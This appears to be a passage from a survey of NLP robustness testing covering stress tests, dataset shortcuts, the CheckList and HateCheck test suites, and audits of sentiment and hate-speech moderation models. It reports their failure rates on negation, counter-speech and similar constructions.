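Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two pre-BERT models on small samples from five of the stress tests by Naik and colleagues. On the word-overlap and negation tests, 100 examples closed more than 90% of the gap between the challenge and original scores of one model, ESIM, which kept its accuracy on ordinary pairs. They concluded that these two tests had exposed gaps in the training data, MultiNLI, rather than an inability to capture meaning.

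Extra training barely helped with spelling mistakes or very long premises. A version of ESIM that processed individual letters also did poorly on the misspellings, so the problem was not just that ESIM treated misspelled words as unknown. The result for long premises means less, because ESIM had lost only 2.5 points on them before the extra training.

On the numerical test, ESIM closed the whole gap after 100 examples, but its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell substantially. It is unlikely to have learned to reason about quantities from so few examples. The test also had its own shortcut, as Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could score more than 80% on it. For example, 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those were labelled "neutral".

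The first result also doesn't necessarily show that ESIM learned anything about negation. When Naik and colleagues retrained a network on their negation phrase, it improved only with that exact phrase. ESIM may likewise have learned only to ignore a few meaningless words at the end of a hypothesis, which would be enough to close the gap.

A question-answering test that added a distracting sentence to the end of each SQuAD passage raised the same problem. After training on 400 examples, BiDAF closed more than 60% of the gap between its scores on ordinary and altered passages, but its scores on ordinary passages fell. It could have narrowed the gap by learning to ignore the last sentence.

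Training a pretrained model on altered examples can make it less accurate on ordinary ones. In *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), a large RoBERTa model trained on 100 to 300 altered claims about tables got better at judging altered claims but worse on the original tests.

The PAWS results on word order distinguish between the explanations more clearly, because training on suitable examples helped BERT a great deal but barely helped the bag-of-n-grams model.

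### Negation and sarcasm in small sentiment models

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, did something similar for the contest's own task, sentiment in film reviews. They compared 20 small models of four designs before and after training them on extra sentences containing a particular phenomenon. All four designs scored about 90% on ordinary review sentences.

The researchers generated the test sentences from templates. In one negation template, "It is false that this thriller movie is extremely good", they varied the words for the genre, the degree and the verdict. The table shows average accuracy before and after the extra training.

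| Design | Negation | Mixed sentiment | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 40.3% → 40.6% | 47.1% → 49.1% | 51.4% → 53.0% |
| Convolutional | 40.3% → 42.5% | 49.9% → 52.7% | 46.8% → 46.8% |
| Recurrent | 47.7% → 63.9% | 51.1% → 63.6% | 55.8% → 48.1% |
| Self-attention | 47.9% → 59.5% | 54.9% → 56.2% | 52.4% → 62.4% |

Before the extra training, every design failed on all three phenomena, scoring near or below chance. The 2017 contest had found the same kind of shared failure. With the extra examples, the recurrent and self-attention models improved on negation, but only the self-attention models improved on sarcasm. The fully connected and convolutional models learned none of the three. A shared failure can therefore have different causes, since some systems had only lacked examples while others couldn't use them.

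The successes were modest, with no score above 64%. They also depended on the amount of extra data. When the researchers multiplied the extra sentences by 500 to offset the much larger ordinary training set, no model improved. Some models improved at 750, but the gains disappeared at 1,000. The paper does not make clear whether some of the extra sentences came from the same templates as the test, which would make the gains less impressive.

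A BERT model with no extra examples scored 79.3% on negation, 69.7% on mixed sentiment and about 85% on sarcasm, although it was no more accurate than the small models on ordinary reviews. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska suspect that pretraining mattered more than the number of layers, because a very deep recurrent network without pretraining reached only 57.9% on negation. The sarcasm score needs some caution because one of the templates has a reviewer who would rather be killed than watch the film, which a model could recognise as negative without detecting any irony.

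### Should a single word predict the label?

Geirhos and colleagues argue that shortcuts are a normal result of how networks learn. Training rewards any feature that separates the labels, whether or not people intended it, and larger datasets usually contain the same patterns. They compare this to an experiment in which rats seemed to tell colours apart but were smelling the paint. They advise against crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its success.

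This leaves open which cues count as shortcuts. Gardner and colleagues argued that in a test of language understanding, no single word should carry any information about the label. "Amazing" appears mostly in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also be negated or sarcastic. On their view, a model that relies on the word has learned how often it appears in favourable reviews rather than how the parts of a sentence combine.

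They also showed how a writer's habits create such cues. If "amazing" would otherwise appear equally often in positive and negative reviews, but writers discard a proportion *r* of the negative reviews containing it, the share of its uses that are positive becomes 1/(2 − *r*). If writers discard half of those negative reviews, two-thirds of the remaining uses are positive. Collecting more reviews from the same writers leaves the imbalance in place and makes it easier to detect, which is why Gardner and colleagues found so many predictive words in a dataset as large as SNLI.

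Minimal pairs don't automatically solve the problem either. Gardner and colleagues calculated that edits remove these cues most reliably when about half of them change the label. In one set of edited film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the edited reviews had as many predictive words as the originals. Ohio State's contest pairs would be similarly lopsided as training data, since 87 of the 99 reversed the label, though the team wrote them as a test.

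Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objected that words can predict labels without any bias in the writing. For no word to predict the label, half of all positive sentences and half of all negative ones would have to contain a negation, which almost never happens in real language.

Eisenstein also distinguished misleading cues from other predictive words. If reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will predict praise in "The pizza was amazing". Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the opinion unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it, so only "pizza" is a misleading cue. Word counts can't separate the two, so someone who knows the task has to decide which words are misleading.

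In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argued that balancing single words is not enough. Their example is a training set of four reviews: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the four word pairs, and if it has learned that "very good" is positive, it will get "not very good" wrong. Balancing every combination of words would prevent this, but it would also leave the model nothing to learn from.

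Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubted that balancing is desirable. People rely on default assumptions, for example that someone who receives a gift is pleased, and a model without them would understand less. They would rather give models more context and let them decline to answer when it isn't enough.

These replies give good reason to reject the idea that every predictive word is a flaw in the data, but the failures that breakers found are still errors. "Gorgeous" is a sensible sign of praise, yet a model that classifies "could have been a gorgeous and well-acted adaptation" as praise is wrong.

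### Failures of outdated models

Geirhos and colleagues warned against overestimating what models can do. Bowman (2021) argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that researchers also risked underestimating them, because they often cited the failures of old models as limits of current ones.

The main example is the SQuAD test with distracting sentences. The best model in the original 2017 study scored 39 F1 on the harder version. BERT later scored 64, and by 2019 XLNet had scored 69, halving the error rate. Papers kept citing the 2017 result as evidence about current systems, often without naming the models that had failed.

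Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers that analysed pretrained models and appeared at a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. The choice of model could change the conclusion. On one small set of Winograd schemas, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model, DeBERTa, scored 96%.

Bowman also criticized the use of adversarial test sets as measures of ability. A model will always score zero on a collection of its own errors, and since people disagree about some labels, someone could even build a test on which a careful person scores zero. Bowman found papers that cited ANLI scores as proof that language models ignore negation, which the scores cannot establish.

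Bowman proposed that anyone reporting a failure state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model.

### Cues in recent language models

The old cues still affect models trained on the old datasets. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the strongest signs of contradiction for a model that reads only the hypothesis. A training method designed to counter such cues lowered one measure of reliance on them only from 49.9% to 45.0%. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) finds that text length can act as a shortcut in detecting sarcasm and fake news. A test set split off from the same data can't reveal reliance on such shortcuts.

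Datasets written by language models can also contain artifacts. Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the instructions that SNLI's crowdworkers had received. BERT models that read only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96% on the generated data, compared with 72% on the human-written data. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, usually to contradict a premise about some other activity. The three generators are from 2023, but anyone who replaces human writers with a model to save money risks the same problem.

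There is less evidence on whether large language models rely on such cues when they answer questions. *Simulating Human-Like Learning Dynamics with LLM-Empowered Agents* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Yuan and colleagues, which found that they relied on word overlap, negation, position and style. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that superficial cues can influence language models that grade other models' answers, and that the influence differed clearly between the models it tested.

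Other recent work uses "shortcut" more broadly, for any way of reaching an answer without the intended reasoning. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reports that models sometimes answer a question that requires two linked facts by going straight from the question to a familiar answer, as the quizbowl systems did with the "I Have a Dream" clue. It cites a study in which performance fell by a factor of almost three when models could no longer use this shortcut.

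*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) tested models such as Claude Opus 4.7 on difficult science problems. Depending on the model, between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers counted as correct came from methods such as guessing, trying every option, or starting from a likely answer and checking it. Those figures depend on an automatic judge's decisions about which solutions were legitimate. Unlike the cues of 2018, trying every option can work on problems from any source.

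*BenchMarker* (2026) applies a test like the hypothesis-only test to multiple-choice questions, having three strong language models answer from the choices alone. Models did much better on the questions that could be answered this way, but slightly worse on those that *BenchMarker* classified as having shortcuts after considering how the models had reached their answers. A model that succeeds without the question may therefore be using knowledge or sensible elimination, so its success doesn't by itself prove that the question is faulty.

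## CheckList and HateCheck: test suites sorted by capability

A breaker's sentence can show that a system sometimes gets a construction wrong, but not how often. The few negation edits that the Ohio State team published aren't enough to estimate a failure rate for negation, especially since the team picked them as examples.

To estimate how often a model fails on a construction, a tester needs many sentences that use it, with labels fixed in advance, and must count the right answers as well as the wrong ones. Naik and colleagues did this for natural language inference with their stress tests. A behavioural test suite extends the idea to a list of abilities, with a small test for each. The approach comes from software engineering, where testers often check what a program does without reading its code.

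### CheckList's grid

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and free software tool for building such suites. The tester fills in a grid with capabilities as rows and three types of test as columns. The paper suggests ten capabilities: vocabulary, taxonomy (synonyms, opposites and categories), robustness to typing errors and irrelevant additions, named entities, fairness, the order of events, negation, coreference, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logical consistency.

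A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known labels. For instance, a sentiment classifier should not label "The food is not poor" negative.

An invariance test changes an input in a way that should not change the answer, such as replacing "San Jose" with "Denver" in a tweet to an airline. In the sentiment tests, a system failed if its label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1.

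A directional expectation test changes an input in a way that should shift the model's output in a known direction. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make it more positive, so a system failed if the sentiment score it gave rose by more than 0.1.

Invariance tests, and directional tests like this one, need no labels, so a tester can run them on thousands of real tweets. But a system that answers "negative" to everything passes every invariance test. The 2017 contest had a similar flaw, because it didn't count a system as fooled if it got both sentences of a pair wrong.

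### A small negation test

CheckList users write most of their examples as templates, which are sentences with slots. The software fills each slot from a list and generates every combination. It also uses RoBERTa to suggest words for the lists. For "I really ___ the flight", RoBERTa predicts "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", and the user sorts these into positive and negative verbs.

Suppose a tester writes the template "The {thing} {negation} {adjective}" with these lists:

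- thing: food, flight, service, seat
- negation: is not, isn't
- adjective: poor, awful, lousy

This gives 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 sentences, all of which a classifier should label positive or neutral. A hypothetical classifier might handle "is not poor" and "is not awful" correctly but fail on "is not lousy" and ignore "isn't" altogether. It would label the 12 sentences with "isn't" and the four with "is not lousy" negative, for a failure rate of 16/24, or 67%. A breaker who tried only "The food is not poor" would have seen a correct answer and missed these failures.

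The example also shows that a large test can look more precise than it is. Another 100 nouns would bring the test to 624 sentences, but the rate would still be 67% and depend on the same six combinations of negation and adjective. The test also needs sentences that should be labelled negative, such as "The food is not good", because without them a classifier that labels everything positive would pass.

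### Failure rates for sentiment systems

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in November 2019, and got similar results when they tested again in April 2020. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa models that had been trained on film reviews and were 92.7% and 94.8% accurate on ordinary review sentences. The table gives failure rates for some of the tests.

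| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain opinion: "That cabin crew is extraordinary" | 4.0% | 15.0% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Negated criticism: "The food is not poor" | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| Negation at the end: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| Praise negated from a distance: "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great" | 98.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 74.0% | 30.2% |
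| Other people's opinions: "Some people hate you, but I think you are exceptional" | 45.4% | 62.4% | 68.0% | 38.8% | 30.0% |
| Question answered "no": "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | 96.8% | 90.8% | 81.6% | 55.4% | 54.8% |
| Location changed (invariance) | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Insult added (directional) | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |

Several of these tests resemble the contest edits that used reported opinions and doubting questions. Single sentences could only suggest that such techniques worked, but these results show that the commercial services nearly always failed when the negation came late in the sentence or far from the words it negated.

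Even so, a system's failure rate for negation depends on the template used to test it. Google's ranged from 54.2% to 100% on the three negation tests in the table, and was 76.4% on another template, "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}". A different author would have written different templates, which could have produced different rates.

Ordinary test data would not have revealed the problem. About 18% of the review sentences used to check BERT and RoBERTa contain a negation, and BERT got 91.5% of those right and RoBERTa 93.9%. Barnes and colleagues had found that the negation in such sentences usually does not change the opinion.

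The research models did better than the commercial services on most tests, even though they were trained on film reviews and the tests were about airlines. They did much worse when the right answer was "neutral", with failure rates above 80%, because their training data had no neutral label.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied the same grid to two other tasks. On pairs of Quora questions, BERT and RoBERTa had scored higher than people on the standard test. Yet when two questions differed only in "before" and "after", such as whether it is unhealthy to eat before or after 10pm, BERT treated them as the same question 98.0% of the time. The results again depended heavily on the template. RoBERTa failed on 34.4% of these pairs, but on none of the pairs about someone's life "before becoming" and "after becoming" an agent.

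The third system was a large BERT model that scored 93.2 F1 on SQuAD, the reading-comprehension dataset. It failed every test in which the question contained a negation and the passage didn't. For a passage in which Aaron is an editor and Mark is an actor, its answer to "Who is not an actor?" was "Mark".

Another test exposed a gender bias. When the passage had the form "John is not a doctor, Mary is", the model wrongly named the man as the doctor 89.1% of the time. With the man and woman swapped, it was wrong only 3.2% of the time.

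### Do testers find more bugs this way?

Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the team responsible for Microsoft's sentiment service, which already had its own tests for negation and other constructions. The team thought of roughly 30 tests and had time to build about 20. It found many bugs it hadn't known about, though the paper gives no count.

In a second study, eighteen people with some NLP training spent two hours, including instructions, testing a BERT model on Quora questions. A comparison group of six got no guidance, six got the list of capabilities, and six got the list and the template software. The table gives averages per person. A serious bug is a test whose failures the participant rated at least 3 on a five-point scale, where 3 means worth investigating and fixing.

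| | No guidance | List only | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Serious bugs | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

People given both the list of capabilities and the templates found almost three times as many serious bugs as people given neither. Most of the gain seems to have come from the list. Adding templates multiplied the number of examples by about 40 but added less than one bug per person, a difference too small to be reliable with six people in each group. Participants rated their own bugs, but someone who had written none of the tests gave nearly identical ratings overall.

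### How HateCheck's authors chose its tests

CheckList users choose their own tests. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) chose the tests in *HateCheck* for a single task, detecting hate speech. They define hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group or at people for belonging to one.

HateCheck draws on a review of earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. Most had no technical background, and most had been targets of online hate. Several complained that moderation systems penalise counter-speech, in which someone quotes or mentions a hateful remark to condemn it.

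The reviews and interviews produced 59 candidate functions. The researchers kept 29 that they could test with a single English text and a label that people would agree on. Of these, 18 cover hateful messages, including threats, slurs, negated statements and altered spellings. The other 11 cover harmless messages that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", which differs by one word from a hateful sentence.

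The researchers wrote 460 templates and filled them with the names of seven groups in turn to produce 3,495 cases. They wrote another 406 cases individually. Ten trained annotators checked the labels, with five judging each case. Their agreement was 0.93 on Fleiss' kappa, far higher than for ANLI. The researchers removed 22 cases whose labels fewer than four of the five accepted, along with all other cases from the same templates, which left 3,728.

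### Why the harmless cases matter

Röttger and colleagues tested two BERT models, one trained on about 25,000 tweets and the other on about 100,000. They also tested two commercial services, Perspective from Google's Jigsaw unit and SiftNinja from Two Hat. The table gives accuracy by type of case and combines the figures for some related tests.

| Type of case | Correct label | BERT, 25,000 tweets | BERT, 100,000 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
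|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derogatory statements | Hateful | 85.0% | 79.3% | 94.5% | 4.5% |
| Threats | Hateful | 89.4% | 79.9% | 100.0% | 3.3% |
| Slurs used as abuse | Hateful | 60.4% | 41.0% | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Reclaimed slurs | Not hateful | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| Profanity in abuse | Hateful | 82.9% | 72.9% | 100.0% | 1.4% |
| Harmless profanity | Not hateful | 99.0% | 100.0% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
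| Negated positive statements | Hateful | 85.0% | 60.7% | 96.4% | 2.9% |
| Negated hateful statements | Not hateful | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Neutral or kind remarks about a group | Not hateful | 21.3% | 55.2% | 66.0% | 100.0% |
| Counter-speech | Not hateful | 27.7% | 31.5% | 16.9% | 79.6% |
| All cases | Both | 63.2% | 60.2% | 76.6% | 33.2% |

The overall scores are misleading because 68.8% of the cases are hateful. A program that flagged everything would beat both BERT models.

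The two negation rows are a better guide. Perspective caught 96.4% of the hateful sentences but also flagged nearly all the harmless ones, such as "No Muslim deserves to die". SiftNinja flagged almost nothing of either kind. Each service therefore averages about 50% across the two rows, the level of chance. If the test had included only hateful sentences, Perspective would have seemed to handle negation almost perfectly. On profanity, by contrast, Perspective was right at least 98% of the time in both rows, so it could distinguish abusive swearing from ordinary swearing.

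Mistakes on harmless cases also harm people. A service that removes counter-speech silences people arguing against hate, and one that removes reclaimed slurs penalises members of the groups it is meant to protect. Average accuracy can hide large differences between terms. The BERT model trained on fewer tweets recognised every reclaimed use of one term and no reclaimed use of three others, though each term had only about 15 cases.

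The same model was right on 34.9% of the templated cases about women, compared with 69% to 74% for the other six groups. The second BERT model did worst on cases about disabled people. The models had the same design, so this difference probably came from their training data.

### What the suites cover and omit

The table compares the breakers' phenomena with the two suites' published tests.

| Phenomenon | CheckList | HateCheck |
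|---|---|---|
| Negation | Several templates | Hateful and harmless cases |
| Hedging and reported opinion | Other people's opinions, questions answered "no" | Hate phrased as a question or an opinion |
| Sarcasm | None | None |
| Numbers | None | None |
| Paraphrase | Synonyms, opposites and reworded questions | Hate phrased in different ways |
| Word order and overlap | Swapped roles, active and passive sentences | Only indirectly, through counter-speech |
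| Coreference | "He", "she", "the former" | Hate that refers back to a group with a pronoun |
| World knowledge | Simple categories, such as a hamster being an animal | Little |

Röttger and colleagues left sarcasm and other humour out of HateCheck because its test cases needed clear labels. Their interviewees disagreed about when a joke is hateful, and one called it a value judgement. This kind of language had the highest break rate in the Ohio State team's contest entry. HateCheck also has no conversations, although workers in the dialogue-safety study had found replies especially useful for hiding an insult.

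Neither suite tests long chains of facts like those in the quizbowl questions. A template can swap one name for another, but the answer to a multi-step question changes with every name, so whoever writes the test would have to look up each new answer.

Users can add tests that CheckList lacks. The Microsoft team suggested "I wish it was good", which implies that it wasn't, and "There was no AC", which is a complaint only to readers who expect air conditioning. Breakers had used both devices in 2017.

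### How much a result proves

A failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good score shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness. Ribeiro and colleagues make the same point about fairness, noting that the commercial sentiment services correctly labelled "I am a black woman" neutral but could still treat groups unfairly in more complex sentences.

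Template sentences are also short and sometimes odd. Few people would write "given it's a Tuesday" in the middle of a complaint about a pilot. The sentences in HateCheck average fewer than nine words, but they are at least believable, since no two annotators called the same one unrealistic. A suite doesn't measure how often a construction occurs, however, so its failure rates can't predict how many mistakes a system will make in use.

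*AutoTestForge* (2025) adds that templates are hard to design and rarely capture how capabilities interact. A real message may combine a negation, a pronoun and a joke, but HateCheck tests different types of expression separately to make failures easier to interpret.

Published test cases can also end up in training data. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, suspected that Llama 3 had been trained on cases from HateCheck. The model scored 84.8 F1 on HateCheck when they asked only whether each text was hate speech, and at most 80.1 when they supplied one of their own definitions. This is weak evidence, because Llama 3 also did slightly better without a definition on a set of real posts. But HateCheck is difficult to keep out of training data because others have copied it into new collections, such as HateModerate, which combines it with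 several other datasets (*When Hate Meets Facts*, 2026).

### Other languages and tests written by models

Researchers have responded to the complaint about narrow coverage by building more suites. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages, with 27 tests in each except Mandarin, which has 25. The suite contains 36,582 cases, according to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023). Multilingual HateCheck omits the tests for reclaimed slurs, which were among the most revealing in English, because most of the languages have no direct equivalent.

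Language models can write more varied sentences than templates can. *SYNTHEVAL* (2024) describes tests written by language models for two sentiment models that were more than 90% accurate on film reviews. In one set, each example contains a writer's past opinion and a revised one. The smaller model, DistilBERT, was right 44.8% of the time when the revised opinion came last and 6.0% when it came first. Like the contest's reversed "but" clauses, these tests change the order without changing the content.

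Generated cases need careful checking, though. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) adapted HateCheck for Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, using translated templates and sentences written by a language model. Native speakers checked samples of each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the generated sentences scored 0.80 to 0.91 for having the intended label (the templates scored 0.95 to 0.98), but only 0.47 to 0.70 for testing the intended function. If many sentences in a negation test don't depend on negation, the percentage a model gets wrong doesn't measure how often it fails on negation.

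### Results for recent models and moderation services

Counter-speech and negation remain difficult. In the study by Melis and colleagues, the small version of Llama 3 wrongly flagged about 94% of statements written to counter hate, even though it did best overall on HateCheck of the three models tested.

Ng and colleagues tested larger models on their own suite and on a related one for Singapore's languages. OpenAI's o3 did best, with F1 scores from 80.2 in Thai to 89.0 in Indonesian. Across the models, scores were high for threats and slurs, weak for harmless sentences that negate a hateful one, and lowest for counter-speech.

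In *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025), Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues ran CheckList-style tests on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, covering sentiment and general questions. After an edit involving negation, the models correctly changed or kept their answers on 78% to 90% of the sentiment items. On yes-or-no questions, the figure was 60% to 68% without background facts and 64% to 84% with them. Each test had only 50 items, so differences of ten points between models may be due to chance.

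Some of the apparent failures may be faults in the tests. One edit changed "common" to "not uncommon", which means almost the same, but under the paper's formula for negation the correct answer should reverse. Another changed "The traffic is heavy" to "She thinks the traffic is heavy". The verdict moved from negative to neutral, and the researchers suggested gender bias. But the second sentence only reports someone's opinion, which is a good reason to judge it differently.

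Audits of moderation tools have found similar problems using text that wasn't built from templates. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial services, including OpenAI's, Amazon's and Google's. All five missed implicit hate and wrongly flagged counter-speech and reclaimed slurs, though OpenAI's and Amazon's did slightly better than the others.

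Chance and Chang (2026) looked more closely at reclaimed slurs in *Policy Over Purpose*. They tested eight language models and moderation tools, plus Perspective, on 300 posts labelled by members of the affected communities. Agreement with the majority label ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance. One tool, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use, but its developers had designed it for chatbot conversations, not social media posts.

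Telling the models what reclaimed language is helped some and hurt others. The F1 score of ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, rose from 0.45 to 0.64 (out of 1), but mainly because the model became more lenient towards all the posts, including the derogatory ones. Comparing the tools with the human annotators is also somewhat unfair to the tools, because the annotators had to assume that each author belonged to the group in question, while a service such as Perspective receives only the text.

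*Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025) compares seven systems, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on more than 1.3 million generated sentences about 125 groups. Their scores for identical sentences differed markedly, so one system's failure rate is a poor guide to another's.

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, though one used a fairly recent model, GPT-5.1. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 could catch most of the hateful posts in a collection of real tweets only by also flagging a great many harmless ones, which shows why a good score on a test suite may not be enough.

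A system can do well on HateCheck and still flag mostly harmless posts where hateful ones are rare. Suppose one post in 1,000 is hateful, and a system catches 90% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Among a million posts, it flags 900 hateful ones and 49,950 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags are right. On HateCheck, where more than two-thirds of the cases are hateful, the same error rates would make over 97% of its flags right.

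Results for commercial services also go out of date when companies change or close the services. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day. After that, researchers won't be able to check HateCheck's original results for Perspective, though they will be able to run HateCheck on newer tools. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) discusses what the closure means for the many studies that used the service for measurement.
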